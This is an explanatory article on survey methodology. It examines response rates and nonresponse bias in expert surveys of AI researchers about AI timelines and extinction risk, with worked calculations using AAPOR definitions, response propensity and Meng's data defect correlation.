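# Response rates and nonresponse bias in surveys of AI researchers

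## The surveys and how their respondents can differ from the people invited

Since the early 2010s, several research groups have asked AI researchers when machines will match human abilities and how likely a catastrophic outcome is. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey was the largest of the four, with answers from 2,778 authors of AI papers, about 15% of the people the organisers reached by email. It included three differently worded questions about human extinction, and the median answer to two of them was a probability of 5% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

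The other 85% did not reply, so the 5% might describe AI researchers in general, or only those who answer emailed surveys about the future of AI. Newer results raise the same doubt. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers questioned in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

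### The main surveys

For every ESPAI wave, the organisers invited people who had published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 they used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2022 they invited a random half of the previous year's authors. 352 people responded in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2023 the organisers added three more conferences and a journal. The 2024 wave had 1,580 responders, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The questions have hardly changed, so the waves are fairly easy to compare. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, published in October 2025 under the same title, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues analyse the 2022 and 2023 waves side by side.

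Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012–13. They invited four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions and how good or bad the long-run effect would be. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied.

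In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. They wrote to 2,652 people and 524 took part. Their question about long-run outcomes was close to the one in ESPAI, and the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2%, as Grace and colleagues report.

The largest survey comes from University College London (UCL). For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to compare their views with the public's. The response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own methods. The UCL team objects to asking for probabilities of catastrophe because they think such questions hide how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. Instead, they asked an open question about the one thing that worries people most,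 and 3% of researchers named existential risks. This figure and the ESPAI median do not measure the same thing, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about something else.

### What ESPAI asked about catastrophe

ESPAI has two kinds of question on the subject. Every respondent received one kind, with instructions to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

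The extinction questions do not come with that assumption. In the basic version, people gave the probability that "future AI advances" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version named a specific cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third returned to future AI advances but added a limit of 100 years. Each responder got one version, at random. Grace and colleagues give these results for 2023:

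| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In the table, extinction from losing control of AI got higher answers than extinction from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because the first is only one way the second could happen and so cannot be more probable. The 2022 wave had the same pattern. Wording therefore moves the results by a few points, whoever answers. It is also unclear how much of these probabilities concerns literal extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges this and notes that some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster.

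### From the whole field to a single answer

The 1,321 answers to the question on future AI advances are a good running example because the organisers published the numbers for nearly every step that led to them.

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 authors' names from papers published in 2022 at the six venues and invited those people. This left out engineers who build AI systems without publishing, and anyone else who had no paper at those venues that year. If the people left out think differently, the results will be biased even if everyone invited responds. Survey researchers call this coverage error.

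The organisers then found email addresses for 20,066 of the names, but 1,607 of those emails bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working addresses. Including those whose addresses weren't found, some 3,300 people never received an invitation. People who had recently changed jobs or left research are probably over-represented among them, though that is a guess.

By far the biggest loss came after that. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question and so count as responders. The other 15,681 did not take the survey at all, which is called unit nonresponse. Some of them may never have seen the invitation, since an email in a spam folder does not bounce.

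The drop from 2,778 responders to 1,321 answers in the last step is mostly due to random assignment. The survey software assigned about half of the responders to this version of the question and a quarter to each of the other two. In total, 2,637 people, or 95% of all responders, answered one of the three versions. Only the remaining 141 are cases of item nonresponse, meaning that they took the survey but skipped the question or left before reaching it. Random assignment makes the group smaller without favoring any opinion, whereas skipping a question can easily be related to what a person thinks of it. AI Impacts suspects that the random assignment is why some readers believe that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions.

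### When missing people distort the result

Nonresponse bias is the difference, due to who answered, between the respondents' result and the result the whole invited population would have given. For example, the respondents' mean on future AI advances was 16.2%. Nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond would have said. If they would have averaged 10%, the mean for everyone, leaving aside people without a working address, would have been 0.15 × 16.2 + 0.85 × 10, or about 11%, and the bias would be about 5 percentage points. If they would also have averaged 16.2%, there would be no bias, even though the response rate would be the same.

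Self-selection biases a survey when people decide whether to answer for reasons connected with the opinions being measured. Nonresponse for unrelated reasons, such as a deadline or a holiday, does little harm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which the organisers of a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard put an adapted version of the ESPAI question to their audience. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in ESPAI. People who attend such an event are hardly typical, but the paper also lists other possible causes, including a change in the wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

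With researchers it is not obvious which way self-selection would push. AI Impacts thinks that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but that there are too few of them to matter much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a different tilt, towards researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. (Someone optimistic about AI's potential could be worried about its dangers as well, so both might be true.)

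A trait that seems unrelated to AI risk can also bias a survey. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a companion paper, reports that responders to Zhang's survey had lower h-indexes than nonresponders. The h-index measures how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite the work. This difference biases the answers only if highly cited researchers hold different views from the rest.

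### What a larger sample does not fix

Sampling error is the chance variation that comes from asking a random part of a group instead of all of it, and it shrinks as the number of answers grows. The 1,321 answers on future AI advances had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points. The standard error of the mean is therefore 23/√1321, or about 0.6 points, so the 95% interval extends about 1.2 points either side of the mean. In 2022, with only 149 answers to the same question, it extended about 3.5 points either side. These intervals don't account for differences between researchers who responded and those who didn't, such as if unworried researchers were more likely to ignore the invitation.

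The choice of whom to invite can also affect a survey's results, separately from nonresponse, and the survey by Müller and Bostrom shows both problems. Participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 24%, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among members of the Greek association. These differences would presumably have remained large even if everyone invited had responded, so a survey of one group cannot stand in for a survey of another.

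The groups also replied at very different rates, from 65% of the participants in the general-intelligence conferences to 10% of the Greek association. Those conference participants made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the responders. Müller and Bostrom report an overall mean of 18%. If the responders in each group resemble the rest of it, weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers that mean to roughly 12%, so nonresponse accounts for about 6 points. Adjusting for nonresponse can't settle whether these four groups were the right ones to ask.

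### Median, mean and share above a threshold

How much selection matters also depends on which statistic one quotes. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. The share giving at least 10% is the fraction of respondents who answered 10% or higher, regardless of how much higher.

Suppose ten respondents give probabilities of 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 80%. The table shows what happens if one of them drops out or if nonrespondents answer.

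| Who counts | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten responders | 5% | 14.6% | 40% |
| The ten without the person who said 80% | 5% | 7.3% | 33% |
| The ten plus three people who would have said 0% | 5% | 11.2% | 31% |
| The ten plus five people who would have said 0% | 1% | 9.7% | 27% |

One very worried person accounts for half of the mean but has no effect on the median. Counting three absent sceptics also leaves the median at 5%, but counting five lowers it to 1%. Many people give the same round number, so the median stays there until enough people are missing, and then it jumps. The share moves more steadily because each person counts equally, however extreme their answer.

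Grace and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023 the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%. Because the median can miss such changes, a stable median is weak evidence that opinions, or the mix of people answering, have stayed the same. It would also take a good deal of selection to produce a median of 5% if the true median were much lower.

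The exact threshold matters for the share. Grace and colleagues describe the results for the extinction questions in their text as the share of people who gave "greater than 10%", but their chart is labeled 10% or higher. The chart must be right, because the share for the question about inability to control AI is 51% and the median is exactly 10%. If more than half of the people had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%.

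### The order of checks

The first thing to check about a result like the 5% median is the response rate, including who is in the denominator, what counts as an answer, and how much a low rate implies about bias. Next come payments and the wording of the invitation, which influence who takes part, and then the people who left partway or skipped questions. One can compare responders with nonresponders using public information such as citation counts, and correct for some of the differences by weighting, which counts under-represented groups for more. No public record shows what the nonresponders think about AI risk, so one can only calculate how many times as likely as unconcerned researchers the concerned ones would have to be to answer before the finding fails. The dispute over whether the surveys overstate or understate researchers' concern depends largely on how plausible this selection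 ratio is.

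## Calculating and comparing response rates

Survey organisers can calculate a response rate in several ways. They can divide by everyone they wanted to hear from or only by the people whose email didn't bounce, and they can count everyone who answered at least one question or only those who finished. The usual figure for the 2023 wave of ESPAI is 15%, but the rate ranges from 12.2% to 15.0% depending on these choices.

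### The 2023 rate step by step

Grace and colleagues report how many people remained at each stage:

| Stage | People | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Names of authors at the six venues | about 21,800 | |
| Organisers found an email address | 20,066 | 92% |
| Email did not bounce or fail | 18,459 | 92% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 85% |
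| Finished | 2,650 | 95% |

"Finished" is a label from Qualtrics, the survey software. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it appears to mean that the person saw the last question, so someone could skip questions and still count as finished.

Nearly all of the nonresponse came from the roughly 15,200 people who had a working address but never opened the survey. Only 492 people opened it and answered nothing.

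The usual rate is 2,778 ÷ 18,459, or 15.0%. Other choices give lower figures:

| Denominator | Answered at least one question | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Working addresses (18,459) | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| All addresses (20,066) | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| All names (about 21,800) | 12.7% | 12.2% |

The 15.0% response rate is fair for judging how well the invitation worked, because it excludes people who couldn't respond because the email never reached them. The 12.7% rate includes them and is better for judging bias, since they are missing from the results just like the people who deleted the email.

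### The standard definitions

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for survey researchers in the United States, publishes standard definitions so that response rates from different surveys are comparable. The definitions divide the sample into complete responses (I), partial responses (P), eligible people who did not respond (called N here), and people whose eligibility is unknown (U). The six response rates, RR1 to RR6, differ in whether they count partial responses as responses and how they treat the unknown cases. In RR3 and RR4, e is the estimated share of the unknown cases who were eligible.

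The last column gives the 2023 ESPAI figures, assuming that the roughly 3,300 authors without a working address are classified as U and that everyone who answered at least one question but did not finish counts as a partial response.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR1 | I | I + P + N + U | 12.2% |
| RR2 | I + P | I + P + N + U | 12.7% |
| RR3 | I | I + P + N + eU | 12.2% to 14.4% |
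| RR4 | I + P | I + P + N + eU | 12.7% to 15.0% |
| RR5 | I | I + P + N | 14.4% |
| RR6 | I + P | I + P + N | 15.0% |

The 15% that AI Impacts quotes has the form of RR6. AAPOR intends RR5 and RR6 for surveys that have no unknown cases, or where it is reasonable to assume that none of the unknown cases were eligible. That assumption makes sense in a staff survey, where a bounced email often means that the person has left the company. It doesn't hold for ESPAI, because everyone on the list had a 2022 paper at one of the six venues. The people the organisers couldn't reach were therefore all eligible, so e is 1, and the correct response rate counting everyone who answered is 12.7%, which is an RR2. The 13.8% is also an RR2, but for a narrower sample of only those authors whose address the organisers found.

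Even 12.7% may be slightly too high. AAPOR expects organisers to set a minimum for what counts as a partial response. In its example, someone who answers fewer than half of the questions has broken off and counts as a nonrespondent. ESPAI counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. But only 128 people answered something without finishing, so a stricter rule could lower the 2023 rate by at most 0.6 percentage points.

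The 15% isn't misleading as long as it is reported with its denominator. Many organisers exclude bounced emails, and the difference of about two percentage points is small next to the 85% who didn't respond. The difference matters more when comparing surveys, because one may have excluded bounced emails and another may not.

### The four waves of ESPAI

The response rate for the first wave comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and the rate for the second comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). A dash means the accounts of that wave omit the detail.

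| Wave | Venues | Invited | Answered | Rate | Payment | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2015 authors | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% | Yes, amount not given | – |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, random half of 2021 authors | about 4,271 | 738 | 17.3% | – | – |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 authors | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15.0% | $50 or a donation | Four or five |
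| 2024 | Top AI venues | – | 1,580 | – | – | – |

In 2023 the organisers also announced the survey by email a few days before the invitation. Most people then got four reminders, on 17, 20, 22 and 23 October. Two pilot groups, which the organisers used to test whether payment raises the response rate, got five reminders.

The 2016 rate is usually given as 21%, which is 21.5% (352 respondents) rounded down. But when the 2016 team compared responders with nonresponders, they counted 406 respondents. The additional 54 may have answered only part of the survey. If so, the response rate including partial responses was 24.8%, and that would be the rate to compare with the later waves.

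The table has no response rate for 2024 because AI Impacts gives the number of respondents on its website but not the number of invitations. The drop from 2,778 to 1,580 respondents therefore doesn't show that researchers had become less willing to answer. The 2024 rate would be 8.6% if the survey went to as many people as in 2023, but 15%, the same as in 2023, if it went to about 10,500.

The denominators for 2022 and 2023 may also differ. In 2022 AI Impacts counted the 4,271 researchers it "contacted" and did not mention bounced emails. If that count includes researchers whose emails bounced, the 2023 response rate calculated the same way is 13.8%, and the rate fell by 3.4 percentage points rather than 2.2.

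The choice of numerator matters even more. In 2022, only 536 of the 738 responders finished the survey, or 12.5% of the people contacted. In 2023, finishers made up 14.4% of working addresses, or 13.2% of all addresses. So a smaller share of the people invited started the survey in 2023, but a larger share finished it. The response rate fell between 2022 and 2023 only if everyone who answered at least one question counts as a responder.

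### Why the rate fell

The usual rate fell by about 4 percentage points from 2016 to 2022 and by about 2 from 2022 to 2023. Each drop is more than three times its standard error, which is too large to be chance. The published numbers are enough to test only some of the possible explanations.

The switch from two venues to six can't explain the drop in response rate from 21.5% in 2016 to 17.3% in 2022, because both waves went to authors from NeurIPS and ICML. Zhang's 2019 survey drew on the same two conferences and had a rate of 19.8%, so the rate fell by roughly two points every three years across the three surveys.

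The second drop, in 2023, may have come entirely from the new venues. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 (58%) had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences. If the same share holds for those who answered, about 1,610 responders came from those conferences. The number invited from them has to be estimated from 2022, when a random half of their authors came to about 4,271 reachable people, which implies about 8,500 in all. If that total was the same in 2023, the response rate was about 19% for the original conferences and about 12% for authors who had published only at the new venues. The rate at the original conferences would then not have fallen since 2022.

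The 19% estimate is rough and probably too high, because AI conferences tend to grow from year to year. If the original conferences had 9% more reachable authors than the year before, their response rate would have been the same as in 2022. They would have needed 25% more for the rate to fall to the overall 15%. The new venues probably explain much of the second drop, and AI Impacts could confirm or rule this out by publishing the number of invitations per venue.

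Researchers who keep getting surveys about the future of AI may tire of them and stop answering. Such survey fatigue would have affected NeurIPS and ICML authors most, because they were the ones invited in 2016, 2019 and 2022. But in the estimate above, they responded more often in 2023 than authors from the new venues. Fatigue is therefore unlikely to explain the second drop, though it could have contributed to the slow decline before it.

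The number of people invited grew from 1,634 to about 4,271 and then to 18,459. A longer list can't directly discourage anyone from responding, since people don't know how many others got the same email. It could lower the response rate indirectly if organisers check addresses less carefully or mail providers treat large mailings with more suspicion. The 2023 wave allows a partial test, because one pilot group of 1,003 people got the same $50 offer as the main group of about 18,000. If larger batches lower the response rate, the pilot group should have had a higher one. However, the pilot group also had four more days and one more reminder, which could explain a difference.

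**Spam filters and a general decline.** In the data, an invitation in a spam folder looks the same as one that the recipient read and ignored. Response rates for telephone and household surveys have been falling for decades, and the same is probably true of email surveys of researchers. Both explanations predict a decline over time, and response rates did fall across the three waves. But the lists also became longer with every wave, and three data points can't separate the effect of time from the effect of list length.

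The main group in the 2023 survey had only nine days to respond, from 15 to 24 October, while the 2016 survey was open for about eight weeks and the 2022 survey for more than seven. Anyone who was travelling or working towards a deadline could easily have missed the 2023 survey, although the four reminders may have made up for some of this. The dates of the responses would help show how much the short window mattered. If many were still arriving on the last day, it probably lowered the response rate by a percentage point or more.

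Changes in the amount paid over the years complicate all of these comparisons. The organisers found in 2023 that payment raised the response rate, so a higher payment may have hidden part of a decline.

### How other expert surveys compare

AI Impacts considers ESPAI's 15% response rate typical or even high for a survey of this kind, though critics often call it low. AI Impacts mainly cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 online surveys, but lower rates for surveys with longer invitation lists. For lists of more than 20,000 people, the expected rate was around 10%.

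The 2023 list, with 20,066 addresses, only just passes that mark. If Hamilton's rates include bounced emails in the denominator, the comparable 2023 rate is 13.8%, still higher than his 10%.

I would not put much weight on this benchmark, though.

Hamilton's analysis is a 2003 industry white paper from SuperSurvey, which sells survey software. People now get far more survey requests by email than in 2003, so a typical response rate today is probably lower than Hamilton's, which would make ESPAI's look better. On the other hand, ESPAI paid $50 for about 15 minutes, while most of the surveys Hamilton analyzed presumably paid little or nothing.

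Grace and colleagues add that low response rates are common among scientists, citing a survey of climate scientists that Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch published in 2010. One survey can show that a low rate has occurred before, but not that low rates are common.

Other surveys of AI researchers are a closer match. The table lists them by date and includes the NLP Community Metasurvey, a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences.

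| Survey | Invited | Answered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% |
| Zhang's survey, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 19.8% |
| ESPAI 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17.3% |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | 6,323 (target population) | 327 | 5.2% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15.0% |
| UCL survey | roughly 100,000 (implied) | over 4,000 | 4% |

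Excluding the metasurvey, the response rate falls with every row. This fits Hamilton's finding about longer lists, but it fits a decline over time just as well, because each survey was also later than the one before. Adding other teams' surveys to the ESPAI waves therefore doesn't help separate the two explanations.

The highest rate in the table is partly due to personal contact. One of the four groups consisted of participants in a conference that Müller had organised, and people are more likely to answer someone they have met. Müller and Bostrom also counted responses in a slightly unusual way. They wrote only once to people who belonged to more than one group, but counted their response in each group.

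AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, uses the UCL survey's 4% response rate to show that ESPAI did well, and describes the two surveys as similar in size and recruitment method. They had similar numbers of respondents, but 4,000 responses at a rate of 4% imply about 100,000 invitations, five times as many as ESPAI sent in 2023. If longer invitation lists do go with lower response rates, list length explains part of the gap, and the 4% reflects less badly on the UCL survey than it seems to.

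### Surveys without a response rate

If organisers post a survey link on social media or send it to a mailing list, they cannot calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many eligible people saw the link. A thousand responses could come from 2,000 readers or from 200,000. People can also forward the link to colleagues who share their views, and unless the organisers check, outsiders can respond and one person can respond twice.

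Organisers can divide the number of responses by the size of the group they want to describe. The 5.2% for the NLP Community Metasurvey uses its target population of 6,323 as the denominator, which is not necessarily the number of people invited. A low percentage may mean that most people declined, or that most never heard of the survey. The closest equivalent for the 2023 ESPAI is its response rate among all names (12.7%), not among working addresses (15.0%).

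ESPAI's organisers email each author a private link, so they know how many people they invited and can look up public information about those who did not respond.

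## Judging what a low response rate implies about bias

A response rate of 15% allows for a large bias, but the size of the bias also depends on how much the nonresponders' answers would have differed from the responders'. That difference can vary between questions in the same survey.

### The basic formula

Let r be the response rate, A the responders' average answer, and B the average answer the nonresponders would have given. The average for everyone invited is rA + (1 − r)B, and the bias is the responders' average minus this:

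bias = A − [rA + (1 − r)B] = (1 − r)(A − B)

The bias is the nonresponse rate times the difference between responders and nonresponders. Suppose 40% of responders and 30% of nonresponders are concerned about AI risk. At a 15% response rate, the bias is 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points, so the survey result is 40% when the figure for everyone invited is 31.5%. At a 60% response rate, the bias is 0.40 × 10, or 4 points. If responders and nonresponders are equally concerned, the bias is zero at any response rate.

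The formula works for means and for shares, since a share is the mean of ones and zeros, but it doesn't work directly for medians. For the ESPAI median of 5%, one can apply it to the share of people who answered 5% or more. The median for everyone invited is below 5% if fewer than half of them would have answered 5% or more.

Comparing 15% with 60% in this way assumes that the 10-point difference stays the same as more people respond. It rarely would, because each person who decides to answer moves from one group to the other. Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 people, of whom 315 are concerned. At first 150 people answer, 60 of them concerned, which is the 15% example again. Then reminders bring in another 150. The new response rate is 30%, but the bias depends on who the new people are:

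| Concerned among the second 150 | Concerned among all 300 responders | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, like the earlier nonresponders as a whole | 35% | 3.5 points |
| 40%, like the first responders | 40% | 8.5 points |
| 50%, more than the first responders | 45% | 13.5 points |

In the last row, the response rate has doubled, but the bias has grown by more than half. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned in a 2013 report on survey nonresponse that extra effort to raise response rates can increase bias.

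### Response propensity

The basic formula treats responders and nonresponders as two fixed groups. In practice someone who ignores an invitation in the week of a conference deadline might have answered it a month later. Survey statisticians therefore often give each invited person a response propensity, the probability that this person answers. If p is a person's propensity, y is the person's opinion and p̄ is the mean propensity, the bias is approximately:

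bias ≈ Cov(p, y) / p̄

The covariance, Cov(p, y), is positive if people with above-average propensities tend to have above-average values of y, negative if they tend to have below-average values, and zero if there is no linear relationship. To derive the formula, note that each person contributes to the responders' average in proportion to p, so the expected result is roughly the mean of p × y divided by p̄. The mean of p × y equals Cov(p, y) + p̄ȳ, where ȳ is the average opinion of everyone invited. Dividing by p̄ and subtracting ȳ leaves the covariance over the mean propensity. (It is an approximation because the number of people who answer is itself partly random.)

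In the example with 1,000 invitations, 19.0% of the concerned people (60 of 315) and 13.1% of the others (90 of 685) answered the first time. The covariance is 0.315 × 0.685 × (0.190 − 0.131), or about 0.0127. Dividing by the response rate of 0.15 gives a bias of 8.5 points, the same as before.

This form shows that the bias depends on why people respond. A full inbox adds nothing to the covariance if it is equally common among worried and unworried people, but interest in the topic could easily affect both whether people respond and what they say.

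The formula also shows why a higher response rate sometimes does not reduce bias. If reminders double everyone's propensity, to 38.0% for concerned people and 26.2% for the rest, the covariance doubles too and the bias is still 8.5 points (the middle row of the table). If reminders instead add 15 points to everyone's propensity, the covariance stays the same while the mean propensity doubles, so the bias halves. Organisers therefore reduce bias most by persuading people who were unlikely to answer.

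### What studies of other surveys have found

To measure nonresponse bias, researchers need to know something about the people who did not answer. Sometimes the sampling list already includes this information, as when a health insurer surveys members whose medical records it holds. Researchers can also match the sample to government records, use a short screening interview that most people completed, or go back to nonresponders and press them to answer.

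Robert Groves, a survey methodologist, collected 30 such studies, with 235 estimates of bias, for *Nonresponse Rates and Nonresponse Bias in Household Surveys* (2006). Bias was common, but the response rate was a poor guide to its size, and most of the variation in bias was between estimates from the same survey. Groves and Emilia Peytcheva expanded the collection to 59 studies and 959 estimates in *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), and again found that surveys with more nonresponse had only slightly more bias. Groves, Brick and colleagues called nonresponse rates "poor indicators of nonresponse error" in *Issues Facing the Field* (2008) and looked for other measures to replace them.

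These results are consistent with the basic formula, in which bias equals the nonresponse rate times the difference between responders and nonresponders. That difference varies so much that it mostly hides the effect of the nonresponse rate.

A second line of research compares an ordinary poll with a more thorough version of it. In 1997 Scott Keeter and colleagues ran one telephone poll over five days, with a response rate of 36%, and another with many of the same questions over eight weeks, with a response rate of 61% (*Consequences of Reducing Nonresponse in a National Telephone Survey*, 2000). Across 91 comparisons the average difference was about 2 percentage points, not much more than chance would produce in samples of that size, and the largest was 9 points. They repeated the experiment in 2003 with response rates of 25% and 50% (*Gauging the Impact of Growing Nonresponse on Estimates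 from a National RDD Telephone Survey*, 2006). This time 7 of 84 questions showed a significant difference, compared with the roughly four that chance alone would produce.

Both experiments included many opinion questions, which makes them more relevant to ESPAI than studies of medical records. But they only show that people who answer after a lot of persuasion resemble people who answer easily. Half of the 2003 sample did not take part even in the thorough version, and their opinions remain unknown.

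Neither line of research provides much evidence about response rates as low as ESPAI's. Most of the surveys in the meta-analyses had rates far above 15%, as did all four of Keeter's polls.

### Surveys with very low response rates

By the 2010s, American telephone polls commonly had response rates below 10%. The Pew Research Center compared such polls with in-person government surveys in which most of the people contacted took part. The polls were about right on party allegiance and religious affiliation, but they greatly overstated how many people volunteer. They also overstated the share who had taken part in a sports or recreation group in the past year by about 16 percentage points. This is probably because people who give their time to community groups are also more likely to agree to be interviewed.

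A more recent case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Bradley, Sejdinovic and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, compared three surveys with official counts of how many American adults had received a first dose:

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | about 1% | 17 points too high |
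| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 6–8% | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a week | about 50% | small |

The two large surveys were far off even though they had weighted their data to match the population. The official counts also contain errors, and *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), an online discussion of the study, addresses this objection. Even if the counts were off by 5%, both surveys would still have been at least 11 points too high.

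The surveys in the table differ in more than their response rates, which weakens the table's apparent support for the view that low response rates are the problem. Delphi–Facebook could reach only people who used Facebook, so some of its error is coverage error. The 50% response rate for Axios–Ipsos covers only people who had already joined a survey panel and leaves out everyone who declined to join. Household Pulse is the best parallel to ESPAI, because the Census Bureau drew a random sample from a good list of addresses and heard from fewer than one person in ten.

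Errors in political polls have been smaller. The AAPOR task force that reviewed the 2020 US presidential polls found that national polls had overstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump by 3.9 points. They understated Trump's share by about 3 points and overstated Biden's by about 1. The task force suspected that Trump supporters had been less willing to take part but could not prove it. A 3-point bias is serious in a close election but would hardly matter for ESPAI, where the question is whether the share of researchers who see a substantial risk is nearer 10% or 40%.

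### Why bias differs between questions

Questions in the same survey share a response rate but can have different nonresponse biases, because the covariance between willingness to respond and the answer varies by question. In Pew's polls, willingness to be interviewed was related to membership in a sports club but hardly related to religion, so the bias was very different for the two questions even though the same people had declined to take part. Two surveys on similar subjects often attract and put off the same sorts of people, so their biases can be similar even if their response rates differ.

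A single grade for representativeness therefore can't describe all of ESPAI. Answers about when machines will be able to do specific tasks could be nearly free of bias while answers about extinction are off by several percentage points, or the reverse. For the same reason, evidence that responders resemble nonresponders in country or career stage reduces concern about bias in the extinction answers only to the extent that these traits are related to opinions on extinction.

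### Why a large sample does not protect

With 2,778 responders, ESPAI 2023 is far larger than most opinion polls, and its defenders sometimes mention this in its favour. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for how little size helps when people select themselves. The error of a sample average is the product of three quantities:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

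Here f is the share of the population in the sample, which for a survey of a fixed list is the response rate. The standard deviation σ measures how much opinions vary across the population. ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and holding the opinion, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is zero if the two are unrelated, positive if people with the opinion are more likely to answer, and negative if they are less likely to. The formula rearranges the covariance formula, using each person's actual decision to answer instead of a probability, so it is exact and assumes only that people report their opinions accurately.

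For ESPAI 2023, the response rate f is 2,778 / 18,459, or 0.15, and √((1 − f) / f) is about 2.38. If 40% of people are concerned, the standard deviation σ is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49. A correlation of 0.05 between responding and being concerned would then produce an error of 0.05 × 2.38 × 0.49, or about 6 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error for a 40% share among 2,778 people is less than 2 points, so the survey's confidence interval would miss the true figure by about 4 points.

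Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of people in a truly random sample who would give an equally accurate average:

effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

For ESPAI this is 0.177 / 0.0025, or about 71. So if the correlation is 0.05, an estimate from the 2,778 responses is about as accurate as one from 71 randomly chosen researchers who all answered.

This formula uses the response rate, not the number of responses. If the organisers had invited ten times as many people and received ten times as many answers, the sample would still be worth 71 random responses, as long as the correlation was the same. But the margin of error would have shrunk from just under 2 points to about 0.6. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data make people more confident in a wrong answer.

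A correlation of 0.05 between being concerned and responding is negligible by most standards, but it is seven times the roughly 0.007, in either direction, that chance alone would typically produce in a group of 18,459 people. Even so, a modest difference in behaviour is enough to produce it. It would arise if 17.5% of concerned researchers responded and 13.8% of the others did. In that case, 40% of responders would be concerned, compared with 34% of everyone invited.

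In his own example, Meng estimates a smaller correlation, about −0.005, between reporting one's vote and supporting Trump, using a large survey from around the 2016 US election. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, responded to a survey, a correlation of this size would make it as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

The correlation depends on the response rate as well as on people's behaviour, so the −0.005 in Meng's example does not show that the error in ESPAI is tiny. At a response rate of 1%, even a strong tendency not to respond produces a small correlation. The −0.005 corresponds to Trump supporters being about 10% less likely to answer than other voters. The same relative difference in ESPAI would shift a 40% share by a little over 2 points.

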